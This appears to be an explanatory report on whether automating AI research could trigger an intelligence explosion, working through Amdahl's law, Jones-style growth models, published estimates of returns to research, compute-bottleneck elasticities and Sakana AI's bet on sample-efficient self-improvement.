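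Anthropic was also less certain in private than in public about how much AI had sped up its research. In a public report in August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that in the private version of that report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D.

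Google reports less progress. It has two warning levels for AI research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a model from autumn 2026, lists both as not reached. Each company defines its own thresholds, so this doesn't show that Google is behind Anthropic.

Data on everyday work suggest that models are much less reliable there than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared two estimates of how long a task OpenAI's and Google's models can complete 80% of the time. One extrapolated METR's results from the models' general benchmark scores, and the other came from the companies' own data on real work. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap must come from the extrapolation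 and from different definitions of a task, but it is too large to ignore. Real projects are also messier than test problems, with unclear goals and unwritten context.

Epoch AI found a smaller gap when it tried to automate its own work, which includes planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65% on the criteria Epoch AI applies to its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors to those two models and four other models, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

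## Whether a closed loop would speed up progress

In 1965 I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The conclusion also requires each improvement to make the next one come at least as fast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this may not happen, because ideas can get harder to find and a slow step in the research can hold up all the others. Both problems can occur even in a laboratory that has automated every research task.

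### One slow step

A formula known in computing as Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up part of a job. If AI does a share *f* of the work, and does it *s* times as fast as before, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

With *f* = 0.8 and *s* = 100, the speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise this only to 5, because the work it can't speed up would still take a fifth of the original time. Raising *f* to 0.95 instead, with *s* still at 100, would give a speed-up of almost 17.

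Anthropic reports an eightfold increase in the code its engineers produce. If that meant coding went eight times as fast, and coding was half the work, research as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.7, although lines of code are a poor measure of speed.

Automating every task that people do would not bring *f* to 1, because some of the time is spent waiting for computers to run experiments, and automating the human tasks doesn't make those runs faster. If this waiting took a fifth of the time, a laboratory with no human staff would be at most five times as fast, unless its agents found ways to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments.

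Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's test set to estimate how quickly the human share of the work is shrinking. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% (range 30% to 73%) of the work that still needs people. If people still did 20% of the work, two more doublings would leave them with about 3%, and the maximum speed-up in the formula would rise from 5 to about 31. The estimate assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about open-ended work, people will still have to do some short tasks long after AI can do much longer ones.

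### When growth feeds on itself

The bottleneck formula describes a single speed-up. To find out whether speed-ups build on one another, most researchers in this debate use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Leaving out a constant, it says that

growth rate of software = *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

*S* is the level of AI software, roughly how much useful work a given amount of computing power can do. *R* is research input. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as software improves. If β is 1, doubling the level of software halves the growth rate for the same research input.

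With human researchers, growth slows unless the company keeps hiring. Automation changes this because better software lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers. If research input grows in proportion to the software, *S* can replace *R* in the formula, and the growth rate becomes *S*^(λ − β). This rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β.

Suppose each round of the loop doubles the level of software, and the first takes 12 months. Each later round then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before:

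| Exponents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | 12 months | 10.1 months | 8.5 months | 30.6 months |
| λ = 0.75, β = 0.75 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| λ = 0.75, β = 1 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 17.0 months | 43.2 months |

After three rounds the loops are still similar enough that an outsider with noisy data might not be able to tell them apart. By the ninth round the difference is obvious, because that round's doubling takes three months in the first loop and four years in the last.

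If the first loop continued forever, its rounds would add up to just over six years, after which software would be infinitely good. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and asks what would stop it. Part of the answer is the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the loop. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the generation time is fixed, progress can still be faster than exponential.

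The generation time may be hard to shorten. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a frontier model can take three months or more. A laboratory can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, or shorten training with more efficient methods, but they say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the generation time for any loop that depends on the newest model.

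### What the estimates say

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio, which economists call the returns to research, is easier to estimate. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If the ratio is above 1, the loop accelerates.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from such estimates that AI progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of hardware. Several researchers have since produced their own figures, including Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI:

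| Source | What it covers | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software in general, with fixed computing power | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Earlier estimate listed by Tadepalli | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

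Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates are also not fully independent. Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff draws on the one Ho and Whitfill used, and Davidson and Houlden start from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI.

Tadepalli's calculation is the easiest to follow. AI models became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed task, while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two rates is 1.07, and a modest error in either rate would put it below 1.

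Davidson and Houlden's estimate involves more judgement. They begin with returns of 1.4 for computer vision and double this because more efficient training also makes models more capable. They raise the result to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then reduce it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to fall over time. Each step is reasonable, but the answer depends heavily on all of them. For example, their evidence for the doubling suggested a factor anywhere from 1.7 to 2.5. Using 1.7 would lower the final estimate to about 1.0, the threshold for progress to speed up.

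They then ask what would happen if AI replaced each researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. That would be 900 times as much labour, but their median guess is that software would progress only eight times as fast at first. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%. They expect the process to end because there is a limit to how efficient software can get. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

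Chan and colleagues get a more dramatic figure from Ho and Whitfill's estimates. If returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The group includes Clune and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They call The AI Scientist an early proof of concept, but they don't use it to estimate the returns.

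Efficiency has to improve fast enough to supply more automated researchers, and Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it only reflects how widely the published inputs vary. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of simulations. The share of simulations that produced an explosion rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

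Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop is already strong enough, with people still in it, for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They calculate that it would be if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and Anthropic's best public model soon scored 16 points higher than its model of February 2025. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point. The staff probably overestimated their gain, Cunningham and colleagues think, which would make the true figure lower. But if the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points,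 it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Such an acceleration could also be narrow. AI might get much better at optimising algorithms, where it can easily check its results, without improving as much at other work. It could also be short. If the code for a calculation already runs at half its maximum efficiency, research can at most double its speed.

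### Can more researchers replace more chips?

All these forecasts depend on how well automated researchers could do without more computing power. Machine learning researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it. If a laboratory gains a million automated researchers but no new chips, most of the researchers may have nothing to run their experiments on.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this objection with a standard economic formula before arguing against it. The formula depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, there is a limit to how fast progress can get with fixed computing power, even with unlimited researchers:

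| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up with fixed computing power |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | About 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Studies of ordinary industries put the elasticity between labour and capital between about 0.45 and 0.87. In American manufacturing it is about 0.7, a value that would limit the speed-up to about sixfold. But these studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Forethought thinks the elasticity in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of chips would matter only late in the process.

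In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

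Whitfill and Wu then assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

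The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, even though the second estimate is supposed to show how that number affects research.

Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, with an elasticity of 1. Computing power then never sets an absolute limit, but extra researchers add less if they don't get more of it. Since about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power, they cut their estimates of the returns to a third of their original values, which puts them all below 1. Davidson and Houlden also assume an elasticity of 1, but reduce their estimate only from 4 to 3 at this step. Ho and Whitfill's cut would bring Davidson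 and Houlden's final figure to about 0.5, and the loop's speed-up would fade. This adjustment accounts for much of the disagreement about whether an explosion will happen.

Forethought's best reply is that progress in algorithms didn't slow over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments because the largest training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI chips. If such experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, so researchers evidently learned a lot from smaller ones.

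Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, answers that experiments called "small" are now very large. At a leading company, one may use hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal improvements that wouldn't show up on a few. Josephson's team tested three well-known improvements on a language model with 165 million parameters, which together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. The team estimates that the transformer made training 10 to 50 times as efficient, but only at large scale.

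*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports Josephson's view, estimating that two major advances bring larger gains at higher scales. Companies at the frontier have gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while developers of small models have gained far less. Limits on computing power could therefore make it harder to use the best ideas and to recognise them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another possible explanation: researchers found methods suited to large scales because their companies kept buying more chips. A laboratory that couldn't buy more might look for different methods and find them.

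Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a large explosion despite limited computing power, meaning that effective training compute would rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. The range is sensible given how little anyone has measured. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. That experiment would provide better evidence than any of these models.

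These models also leave out money. A company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips. A loop that would fade on fixed hardware may therefore keep going while investment lasts, which helps the largest companies most.

### Self-improvement on modest computing power

Sakana AI is betting that it can do without such an advantage. It wants its self-improvement engine to be the most "sample-efficient", meaning the engine needs the fewest attempts to find an improvement, and says the results should compound on "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets". Its main example is ShinkaEvolve, which needed only 150 attempts to solve optimisation problems that the company says are intractable for brute-force search.

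This is good evidence that a well-designed search can avoid many wasted attempts, which is valuable when each attempt takes a lot of compute. But the total compute is the number of attempts multiplied by the compute each one needs. A small program may take seconds to test, whereas testing a new way of training language models requires a training run.

ShinkaEvolve's search for a balancing loss ran for 30 rounds, and the winner was later checked on a larger model at three settings. Each run in that check needed about 70 times as much computing power as a test in the search. If each round of the search trained one model, the check took about seven times as much computing power as the search.

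Training a frontier model takes far more compute still. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one test in the search took at most 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. Davidson and Houlden assume, as a rough guess, that training a model able to automate AI research would take 10²⁸, over a billion times as many. Finding a better loss in 30 attempts instead of 3,000 cuts the search's compute a hundredfold, but the final training run would still take as much. That run would need less compute only if the new loss made training more efficient, and nobody can be sure that it does so at that scale without training a model much larger than those in the search.

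Better methods can make training cheaper. Josephson cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU hours on restricted chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million on more powerful ones. Much greater savings may be possible in principle. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, 10,000 times fewer than their figure for the AI model they compare it with. But even DeepSeek's run was far beyond an academic budget, and DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale.

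Sakana AI replies that its limits are an advantage. It argues that human intelligence came from evolution under strict constraints, and that Japanese manufacturers succeeded by redesigning the factory floor instead of relying on natural resources. The company says that a laboratory in Japan must be efficient, and that the methods it finds are the most likely to be useful outside the United States and China.

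A laboratory that can't rely on more chips has good reason to look for methods that need less computing power, and it may well try ideas that richer laboratories ignore. But that need doesn't show that such methods exist or that a search with little computing power will find them. The brain runs on very little power, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to produce it. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race* calls the plan plausible but still an unproven strategic bet.

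Even Forethought's optimism about progress on fixed hardware gives Sakana AI only limited support. Forethought modeled whether a company that already has enough chips to run a vast automated workforce could keep accelerating without buying more. A smaller laboratory would start with far fewer automated researchers and smaller experiments.

### What the price of a paper leaves out

The AI Scientist provides a number for one part of these models, the cost of research input. At Clune's figure of about $140 per paper, a million dollars would pay for roughly 7,000 attempted papers. The models also require an estimate of how much those papers would improve AI software, which no experiment with The AI Scientist has measured.

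Suppose one paper in 1,000 contained a method that made training 1% cheaper. The million dollars would then buy about seven such methods, which would be worth a great deal to a company that spends billions on training. But the company would have to find them among 7,000 papers, and testing the candidates on large models could easily cost more than writing all the papers. If none of the papers contained a useful method, making papers cheaper would not speed up the loop.

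A laboratory could measure progress per paper by giving the system a fixed budget, applying its best findings to a new model, and comparing that model with one trained without them. It could then repeat the test with a larger budget to see how quickly the returns diminish.

In The Agentic Scientist, a second worker sped up the search but a third and fourth did not help, which is some evidence about λ, the exponent for duplicated work. If this held more widely, running thousands of copies would add very little. But this was a single small test, and workers that coordinated better might avoid repeating one another's ideas.
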